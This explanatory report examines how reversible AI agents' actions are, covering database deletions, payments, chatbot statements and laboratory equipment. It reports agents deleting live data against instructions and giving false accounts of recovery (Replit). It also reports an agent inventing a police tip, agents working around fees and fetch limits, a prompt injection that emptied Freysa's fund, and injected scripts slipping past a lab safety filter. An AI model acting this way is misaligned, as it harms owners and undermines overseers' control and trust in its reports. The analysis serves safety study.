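I think Railway has the weaker case on the missing delay. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posted on Railway's forum after deleting the wrong volume through the same programming interface (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, so Railway's staff knew about the gap. If the disaster backups covered this customer too, the employee was also wrong to call the loss permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to the backups.

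#### The rule the agent broke

The agent was working under written instructions against actions like this. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Read literally, that rule may not cover deleting a volume, which isn't a Git command. But Crane later opened his rules file on camera for the software company ServiceNow, whose *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes a direct ban on running destructive commands without a request. Railway's server never received the agent's instructions, so they couldn't make it refuse the deletion.

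In a reply that the press called a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but ServiceNow points out that a model can produce a convincing explanation that has no causal connection to what happened. The session log is better evidence, because it records what the agent read and which commands it ran. ServiceNow concludes that the architecture was to blame, not the model, but it sells software for controlling agents and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

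### Replit: a freeze and a false report

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software company founders, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had assumed that the version he was developing and the version in use had separate databases, but they shared one. Any destructive command run during development therefore immediately affected live data, even if nobody had published a new version.

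The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he posted on July 20 that nobody could enforce a freeze in such a tool, and seconds later the agent broke another freeze.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that rollback didn't work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without any intent to deceive, but it also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion.

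Fortune quotes the agent as saying, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." That looks doubtful too, because Lemkin had been building the app for nine days, though he may have spent longer collecting the records.

The PocketOS agent made a similar error when it called its deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", two days before Railway restored the data. An owner who believes such a claim may stop looking for data that could be recovered. It is safer to stop the agent after a deletion and ask the host which copies exist, especially since agents that attempt repairs can make the damage worse, as they did in Trofimov and Novikov's simulated apps.

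Replit did not dispute the main facts. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted live data during a development session, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, and announced a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

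Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how users can roll the development database back to a checkpoint and restore the live database to an earlier point in time. Customers on the Core plan can take the live database back only seven days.

The Stack is more sceptical of Lemkin. It notes that he never published his exact prompts, and it considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built test project. Without the prompts, outsiders can't judge how clear the freeze instruction was. More importantly, Masad's admission confirms that a development agent could delete live data.

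### Deletions with other outcomes

Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as his course platform. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description. According to Chandler, the agent created duplicates by mistake and then deleted the course platform's live database while trying to remove them. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Amazon, the host, restored the data within 24 hours.

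Grigorev admitted letting the agent run even Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed his last safety layer. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, stored more backups in more places and began testing every day whether he could restore them, but none of these precautions involved changing the agent.

Other owners fared worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work.

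Even a good recovery system may not cover the layer where the damage occurs. After the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward". Then another customer, a children's education business, lost every table in its live database when a command ran inside it. The owner had read Abdelwahab's post and asked for the disaster backups. The answer, in docrocket-mad's Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that Railway's safeguards apply when someone deletes a volume. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The owner turned to decoding the database's log of recent changes and suggested that Railway warn customers more clearly.

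An agent with a database password can cause the same kind of loss without sending a request to Railway, so a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes wouldn't prevent it.

#### Anthropic's internal log

Anthropic has published several more cases from this log, without saying how often they occur or how each one ended. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent searched for matching names and deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The commit point was when the server accepted the deletion. The way to undo it would be to upload the branches again from any computer that still had them, though the user may have assumed that colleagues' copies were out of reach. The server had no rule against deleting shared branches.

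In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The upload was the commit point. Deleting the file would not undo it, because anyone with access to the cluster could already have copied the token. The engineer would have to revoke the token and create a new one. The agent should not have been able to read the token.

The log also includes attempts to run *migrations*, which change a database's structure, against a live database. Anthropic describes these only as attempts. If one had gone through, the commit point would have been when the database applied it. Programmers often write a reverse migration to undo the change, but if the original migration drops a column, the reverse migration can only restore an empty one. The team would need a backup to recover the column's contents. A login that works only on a test database would have blocked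 these attempts.

Anthropic attributes these three cases to overeagerness. Its reviewer now blocks vague cleanup requests that would delete shared branches, as well as posting code to outside services. It stopped one agent from using GitHub Gist, a site for posting pieces of code, to share a script for debugging. Deleting such a post would not remove copies that strangers had already made.

### What can incident collections show?

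The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes both the PocketOS and Replit cases, but its entries can preserve an early version of events. One of its three PocketOS reports, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), appeared before the recovery and refers to the "irretrievable destruction" of the company's database. The summary in the AI Incident Database's Replit entry, *SaaStr*, still mentions "significant data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

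The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor and labels its summaries as AI-generated. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also records significant data loss. The entry lists the case under real estate as well as IT hosting, apparently because the summary describes PocketOS as a "rental management platform" without mentioning cars. Anyone who uses such labels to count incidents by industry or severity will repeat these errors.

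Both collections depend heavily on what the press covers. Crane, a founder who writes well, drew more than 6.8 million views within days of posting. The customer who had lost a live database through the same Railway interface eleven days earlier received one reply on a forum. In that case a person, not an agent, had chosen the wrong volume, so it wouldn't qualify for an AI collection even if journalists had noticed it. Because the collections leave out human mistakes like this one, they can't show whether agents delete more databases than people do.

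Quick recoveries are also less newsworthy, and companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes. Some dramatic stories rest on one person's word. For example, in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer alleges that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the largest count, listing 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for securing data and agents, so it benefits from a high number. Even if the count is accurate, a company can't use it to estimate how likely such damage is without knowing how many deployments the cases came from. If they came from 10,000 deployments, there was about one case per 53 deployments, and if they came from 10 million, about one per 53,000.

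Counts from different sources can't be added together either, because the sources count different things and a famous case like PocketOS can appear in several lists. Chandler reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Many of those actions may have damaged nothing.

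Incident collections are much better evidence of how deletions happen, and a team can test its own systems for the weaknesses they reveal. After reading about PocketOS, for example, the team could try to delete a throwaway project with each token its agent can reach.

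## Can payments, contracts and messages be taken back?

Railway could restore PocketOS's database from its own copies, but a payment, a promise or an email ends up with somebody else, and the sender usually needs that person's cooperation to take it back. A supplier who receives a wrong transfer may have already spent the money, or may turn out to be a fraudster. Information is even harder to take back, because even a willing recipient can't forget what they have read.

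How long a payment, contract or message can be taken back depends on the rules of others, such as a bank, a court or a mail provider. After that time has passed, the sender can still make amends, for example by paying for the damage or publishing a correction.

### Cards, instant transfers and cryptocurrency

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The merchant can refund the buyer, or the buyer can dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the merchant in a *chargeback*. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days for most kinds of dispute. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act separately gives credit card holders 60 days from the statement to report a billing error.

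But a dispute needs a recognised ground, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. A buyer whose agent ordered the wrong printer has no such ground if the merchant delivered it as ordered.

Reporting the purchase as fraud may not help either. Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule refers to persons, so how it applies to software is open to dispute. It doesn't cover business accounts, so the shop with the support agent couldn't rely on it.

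Instant bank transfers leave almost no time to react. EU law requires the money to reach the recipient within ten seconds. The Federal Reserve's rules for FedNow, its instant payment service, make a transfer final once it settles. The sender's bank can still ask for the money back, but the recipient can normally refuse.

Some protections apply before or after the transfer instead. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before they send the money. This could stop the fraudster who emails the shop new bank details in a supplier's name, but only if the agent holds off when the bank warns of a mismatch. In Britain, banks must compensate most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending an instant transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, though the fraudster may keep the money. This compensation may not cover a customer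 whose agent was tricked.

No bank or card company can reverse a Bitcoin payment. The sender can sometimes replace it while it waits to be added to the network's shared ledger, which grows by one batch of transactions, called a block, about every ten minutes. After that, only the recipient can send the money back. The companies behind some *stablecoins*, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze tokens held at a particular address, which stops a thief from spending them but doesn't return them to the owner.

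In November 2024, an agent in an online game called Freysa lost money this way. The agent controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid for each message they sent to try to get the money. The first 481 attempts failed. In the 482nd, a player claimed that the agent's function for sending money out was meant for receiving it, and offered to make a donation. The agent called the function and sent the player the whole fund, worth about $47,000.

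The agent refused 99.8% of the attempts but still lost the entire fund, because one call could empty it and no one could reverse that call. The loss wasn't theft, since the organisers wanted somebody to win.

### What a payment mandate proves

Payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a website they trust. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard, led by Google, for payments in which an agent does the buying. It is meant to let a merchant verify that the user authorized the agent to make a particular purchase, and to help determine who is accountable if something goes wrong.

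AP2 uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what the user approved. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods on specific terms, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out separate procedures for when the user is present and when the user is away.

If the user is present, the merchant signs a description of the purchase, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The user sees the exact purchase there and signs it. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the mandate to the merchant's description, so the agent can't get approval for one basket and pay for another.

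A user who will be away signs limits in advance, for example allowing the agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for at most 120 dollars. The agent later chooses a pair and signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment. Both checks must run in ordinary code, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The limits therefore hold even if a malicious web page has taken over the agent. If an agent processing invoices tried to renew a subscription, it would fail the check unless somebody had signed limits broad enough to allow the renewal.

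One rule relies more on the shopping agent's good behaviour, even though AP2 treats the agent as untrusted. After presenting a signed set of limits, the agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. This is meant to stop it from approving several purchases with one permission. A payment company would be wise to refuse a permission it has already honoured. AP2 also recommends that each permission expire as soon as the task allows.

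The merchant and the payment companies return signed receipts, and in a dispute the mandates and receipts together show what the user and each company saw. Deciding the dispute is outside AP2's scope, and the specification has no procedure for reversing a payment. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, AP2 doesn't move money itself, and a purchase it has approved can be settled by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The time allowed for reversing a payment therefore depends on the payment method.

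The signed record can also weaken the user's position in a dispute. Suppose the agent buys shoes in the right size and price range, but the user finds them ugly. Without a signed mandate, the user could at least argue that the purchase was unauthorised, but with one, the merchant can prove that the user authorised any pair within the limits. Anyone signing a mandate should therefore expect that the agent might make any purchase it allows.

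### When a company has to honour what its chatbot said

A message can also cost a company money. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

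Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto the same day and a return flight on November 16, then applied for the reduction on November 17. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of it against another.

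The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss that follows from reasonably relying on it. The tribunal didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. But it calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, so Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had promised. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total the tribunal used, so the award looks slightly too low.)

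The commit point was the chatbot's reply, which became harder to undo as Moffatt relied on it. Air Canada had only hours to correct the reply before Moffatt bought the first ticket. A correction before November 16 could still have prevented the loss of about $340 on the return flight. In February the airline said it would update the chatbot, but that could help only later customers.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the decision deserves. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on automated tools with fixed programming. In an email to a list of legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expects many similar disputes. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, but still reads the case as a reminder that companies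 are responsible for their AI tools.

Air Canada said that its terms excluded liability but didn't produce them, and it gave no evidence of the correct fare. A company that produced its contract might have a stronger defense. The decision concerned a chatbot that only gave information, so it leaves open what happens when an agent accepts an offer.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. The act lets a person avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. This exception protects a customer who mistypes an order to a shop's agent, but not a shop whose own agent makes the mistake.

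A company may be able to reverse a transaction without having the legal right to. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs (not language models) to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its own contract by cancelling them.

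### Delayed sending, deletion and recall

An email reaches its commit point when the recipient's mail server accepts it. The internet mail standard has no command for taking it back after that, so features that seem to do so rely on other methods.

Gmail's "Undo Send" works by holding the message for up to 30 seconds, so a user who presses "undo" stops a message that hasn't left yet. This delay is a feature of Gmail's website and apps. An agent that sends through Google's programming interface doesn't get it, just as it can't use the cancel button in Stripe's Dashboard. The shop would have to build its own delay, for example by having the agent put outgoing emails in a queue.

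*Deletion* removes copies of a message after delivery. For about two days after sending a WhatsApp message, the sender can delete it from everyone's phones, which leaves a notice in its place. Anyone who has already read the message still knows what it said and may have a screenshot.

Fully recalling a message would mean getting every copy back before anyone had used it. Microsoft Outlook comes closest when the message stays within one organisation, because that organisation controls both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. It can't remove a message from a customer's mailbox at another company. If the support agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the shop can ask the stranger to delete it but can't check whether they did.

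Published material spreads faster because anyone can copy it. During the security tests in which Claude models reached the internet by mistake, one of them published a software package. According to Axios, the package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Taking it down prevented further downloads but couldn't undo what it had already done on those systems.

### A false tip about a murder

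Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups the incidents into four kinds: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching pages. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves in their own statement.

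On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings. It was carrying out example tasks it had invented for random webpages, and its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

The model wrote the tip as someone who remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant. The website contained no description of the perpetrator, as Anthropic noted in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, so the model had invented both the witness and the match.

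The commit point was submitting the form. From then on, only the police could keep the tip out of an investigation, and they didn't know it came from a machine. Their website marked it as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips. Police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems.

After finding the tip on September 28, Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7 and met with them the next day. The police then found the submission in the website's tip records, Fortune reports.

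The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip, having taken 72 days to notice it and nine more to report it. A faster warning after the discovery would have helped a little, but most of the delay occurred because nobody checked what the agent had submitted.

Anthropic says the incidents it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. The police agree that the impact was limited but credit their own safeguards. They also said the limited impact didn't make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide. The small harm is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's controls work, because someone else's spam filter stopped the tip. If the filter had let it through, detectives might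 have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Criminal law may be of little help when an AI model sends police a false tip. KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* notes that Pennsylvania generally makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to the police. The model isn't legally a person, and Anthropic's employees apparently didn't know about the tip at the time.

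Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits the evaded fees and fetching limits better than the tip, because nothing was blocking Claude on the police website and submitting a form was a natural way to perform an example task there. In a separate case in the report, a model submitted forms to a government website even though its task required it to stop before submission.

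Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Turning off access protects outsiders better for now, because an agent without internet access can't submit a form, no matter how it interprets its instructions.

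Errors about the incident have spread too. The Straits Times listed the White House among the affected organisations, but Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House on cases involving government websites. The newspaper can correct its article, but the correction won't reach everyone who read the original.

### Undo routes compared

The windows below are for typical cases, and a particular bank, contract or mail program may have different rules.

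| Effect | Undo window | Who can reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Usually 120 days for a dispute | The merchant, or the card issuer if the buyer has a valid ground | The goods, if they have arrived |
| Instant bank transfer | None after settlement | The recipient, if willing | The loss, unless a bank has to refund it |
| Bitcoin payment | Sometimes minutes, until a block includes it | The sender during that time, then only the recipient | A permanent public record |
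| Purchase under an AP2 mandate | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method | Signed proof that the user authorised it |
| Wrong statement to a customer | Until the customer relies on it | The company, by correcting it | A possible duty to pay damages |
| Contract made by an agent | Depends on its terms | Both parties together, or a court | A claim for breach if one side simply cancels |
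| Email to another organisation | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail's own apps, none through its programming interface | The sender, before it leaves | The recipient's copy and memory |
| Email within one organisation | Until somebody reads or forwards it | The organisation's mail system | What readers already know |
| Published software package | Until the first download | The publisher can only stop further downloads | Copies, and whatever they did when they ran |
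| False tip to the police | Until somebody acts on it | The police, by discarding it | An entry in the tip records and any time spent on it |

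## What is different about physical actions?

An agent operates equipment with the same kind of tool call that it uses to issue a refund, but the physical effects can be harder to undo. A shop can correct a wrong refund by charging the customer again, but nobody can restore a sample that an instrument has used up, and compensating a person for an injury doesn't undo it. Physical effects also take time and can continue after the agent has finished, so stopping the agent may not stop the harm.

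### How text reaches equipment

In a home, commands usually go through a hub, a program that controls the household's devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) connected agents to a popular hub called Home Assistant. The hub's built-in interface for language models excludes administrative tasks, so the researchers used its general programming interface, which gave the agents roughly the access of a privileged user. The test home had simulated devices and a real smart light, none of them critical.

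Laboratory instruments from different makers rarely share a set of commands. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) gives each instrument a driver with "read" and "write" commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". An agent can combine these commands into a script that the instruments run without the agent. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera, and then wrote a script to align the laser. The script runs as a single command, so a person who approves that command approves every movement in the script.

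To move a robot, a model can specify a position for the gripper and let ordinary software calculate how each joint should turn. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which this software rejects positions the arm can't reach but doesn't guarantee a collision-free path.

Factories run their machinery with small industrial computers called *programmable logic controllers*. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how OPC UA, a common industrial standard, connects these controllers to other software. A model can also write the controller's program, which then repeats many times a second and keeps running long after the agent's last call.

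| Equipment | Commit point | What nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | The bolt moves | Whatever happened while the door was open |
| Home heating | The thermostat accepts the new temperature | Fuel, or pipes that froze |
| Laboratory instrument | The instrument starts the operation | The sample and the chemicals |
| Robot arm | The arm starts to move | An injury or a broken object |
| Industrial controller | The controller applies the new value or program | Spoiled product, damaged machinery |

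### When stopping is dangerous

Some processes supply their own energy once started. Many chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that the heat such a reaction produces rises exponentially with temperature, while the heat that cooling removes rises only linearly. Above a certain temperature, cooling can't keep up and the reaction goes into *thermal runaway*, which can end in an explosion. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns that a drier can hold enough heat after it is shut down to make leftover powder decompose.

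Cutting the power can cause harm too. A robot arm may drop what it is holding, and a cooling pump stops. Engineers therefore define a *safe state*, a condition in which the equipment can remain without hurting anyone. For an arm holding a flask of acid, the safe state may be standing still with the motors on. For a reaction that produces heat, it may be turning the heater off but leaving the cooling and the stirrer on.

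An *interlock* is a device that prevents an action, or forces a safe one, depending on a physical condition. A microwave oven's interlock stops it from running with the door open. An *emergency stop* is a control, often a red button, that a person uses to halt a machine. The international standards body ISO (1996) wrote that an emergency stop should back up other safeguards and must not replace them. The later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), describes a type of stop in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. An agent that can send the restart command and tends to retry after a failure could defeat this rule.

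Engineers build these devices separately from the controller because a shared fault could disable both. If one program both sets and checks the temperature, a misread sensor makes both the setting and the check wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that interlocks and emergency stops keep working even if the model, the network or their coordinating software fails. For process plants, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and never gives the language model authority to execute anything.

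Manufacturers can build machine learning into the safety device itself, but EU law treats this as a higher risk. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2023 machinery regulation.

### A laboratory agent heats a mixture

Suppose an agent heats a mixture to 120 °C and keeps it there while it reacts. A pump circulates oil at 120 °C around the vessel. The oil warms the mixture at first and later carries away the heat of the reaction. At 3:00 the agent mistakes the pump for one on another bench and switches it off.

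IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, from the professional body for chemical engineers, gives a formula for how far a mixture can rise above its coolant before it becomes unstable:

ΔT = RT² / E

Here *T* is the critical temperature in kelvin, *R* is the gas constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which determines how sharply the reaction speeds up with heat. With an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, the limit is about 14 degrees, so the critical temperature is 134 °C. The time the batch takes to reach that temperature is the *time of no return*, after which repairing the cooling can't save it.

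Suppose the reaction releases 10 watts per kilogram at 120 °C, each kilogram needs 2,000 joules to warm by one degree, and no heat escapes. At first, the mixture warms by only 0.3 degrees a minute. It reaches 134 °C after about 28 minutes.

| Time | Mixture | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 20 °C | The agent proposes the heating step | Decline, at no cost |
| 2:05 | 20 °C | The heater accepts the setting (commit point) | Switch it off and perhaps keep the mixture |
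| 3:00 | 120 °C | The agent switches off the pump | Restart the pump |
| 3:23 | 130 °C | Last useful moment to restart the pump | Restart it now |
| 3:28 | 134 °C | Cooling can no longer keep up | Get everyone out |
| 3:45 | Rising very fast | Thermal runaway | Stay away |

In this example, the cooling takes five minutes to recover, so the last useful moment to act is five minutes before the time of no return. If the person on call needs ten minutes to see the alarm and reach the bench, the alarm has to sound by 3:13, when the mixture is still below 125 °C. An alarm set at 130 °C would sound too late. Stronger or colder cooling would leave more time.

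Stopping the agent or switching off the heater at 3:10 wouldn't help, because by then the reaction supplies the heat. An emergency stop that cut all power would also stop the stirrer and make it impossible to restart the pump. A temperature switch that starts a second pump at 125 °C would act at about 3:14 without anyone having to notice the mistake, but the agent must have no way to turn that pump off.

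### An agent in a physics laboratory

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such separation into a real experiment, described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write and run control programs for equipment at Duke University that traps charged atoms and molecules and cools them with lasers.

A program called the safety filter sits between the agent and the equipment and blocks every call that lacks its own specific permission. The agent can get this permission automatically if its script passes a simulation, in which the filter checks each operation against limits a person has set for the device. No language model is involved in this decision. Operations that risk irreversible damage to the hardware need a person's permission. The filter always blocks operation of a device that releases oxygen, and the oven that supplies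 the atoms has no connection to the agent.

The agent calibrated the experiment in five stages and needed the operators' advice in one. A later task, cancelling magnetic noise from the power lines, required repeated advice. The agent knew the physics but kept refining approaches that had stopped working.

The team also attacked its own filter with 1,932 scripts on a second experiment at the University of Maryland. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts and rejected every script that openly exceeded a limit. Some disguised operations got through, and one route could run a file that the agent had written before the filter reviewed it. The simulation assumes that every light measurement comes back dark, so it checks only one possible path through a script that reacts to measurements. The filter rejects such scripts when it recognises them.

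A weakness of the human permissions is that the operator can make one reusable, so a single approval may cover many actions. The filter checks only whether an operation stays within the device's limits. In the heating example, a filter like this would let the agent switch off the pump unless somebody had thought to forbid it.

Simulation can also mislead. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), *When the World Is the Test Suite*, describes a controller for robotic endoscopy that looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data. All 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop.

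### Do agents recognise a dangerous step?

If agents reliably noticed hazards, they could stop and ask before anything irreversible happened. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five dangerous requests, most of which sound ordinary. In one, a robot is told to put a can on a burner, but the can holds compressed air and could explode. In another, it is told to put a "black brick" into water, but the brick is a lithium power bank.

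The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they sent their commands. Six of the models then controlled the real robot in 864 trials. They refused in 18% of the trials in which they chose positions for the gripper. Three of them also ran trials in which they set the angle of each joint, and they refused in 41% of those.

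The drop in refusals persisted when the prompt identified the can as compressed air, so missing information doesn't explain it. Models that only described a plan refused in 51 of 70 samples, but models that moved the simulated gripper never refused. On the real robot, the models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability.

Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image. The models seem to check for danger only at the beginning, which is poorly suited to tasks like the heating example, where the danger develops an hour in.

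The study used one wording per task, and another language model labelled the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues also note that models refuse more often when they suspect they are being tested, so they may refuse even less often in ordinary use.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI models in the Codex harness on 36 simulated tasks, giving agents credit for asking for confirmation as well as for refusing. No agent did either in any task. In the tasks where the user meant no harm (17, judging by the percentages), between 71% and 100% of runs ended in an unsafe state. GPT-6 Astra's figure rose from 71% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. The remaining runs were safe only because the agent tried the task and failed, so a more skilful agent is more dangerous in these tasks. Every task contained a hazard by design, so these figures don't show how often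 ordinary requests go wrong.

The researchers repeated five tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and the agent caused the harm every time. In one, it wiped a bare computer memory module with a visibly wet tissue. The paper describes another benign task in two different ways. The text says the task was to carry a cup of water over a memory module, but a caption gives the instruction as pouring the water onto it. An agent that followed the caption's instruction would not have overlooked a hazard, because it would have been doing what it was told.

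The same tests included prompt injection, which succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. Some of these attacks tried to make the agent change the movement limits in the robot's configuration file. Another had the arm press a key on a computer to accept a dialog meant for a person. If an arm can reach the keyboard, a confirmation on that screen doesn't prove that a human gave it.

Models' knowledge of laboratory safety is uneven too. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) questioned people and models about 164 laboratory tasks, using images from a robot's cameras. People scored 87.3 for safety and GPT-5.2 scored 53.7. Newer models may do better, but *CAPSafe* (2026) found that a model can judge single actions well and still produce an unsafe long plan.

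### What is in use in 2026

Agents that take physical actions are furthest along in homes. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, both launched in 2025, use language models to control household devices. Research systems add checks. For example, *AdaHome* (2026) rejects invalid device settings and asks the user to confirm ambiguous commands.

*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that some laboratories already use robots and AI to run experiments around the clock. A student at home can pause a robot but can't wipe up a spill. Anthropic's sample of tool calls also included some laboratory handling.

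MHS is still a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers. QuEra, a quantum computing company, used it to have an agent develop a controller that restores a laser's frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. At the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and researchers had to explain the cause. Anthropic says its models' physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

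General language models have so far controlled robots directly only in demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of 2,100 simulated trials, which put it ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the same public ranking. But Zhang and colleagues halted their tests on real robots after the model repeatedly took unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt.

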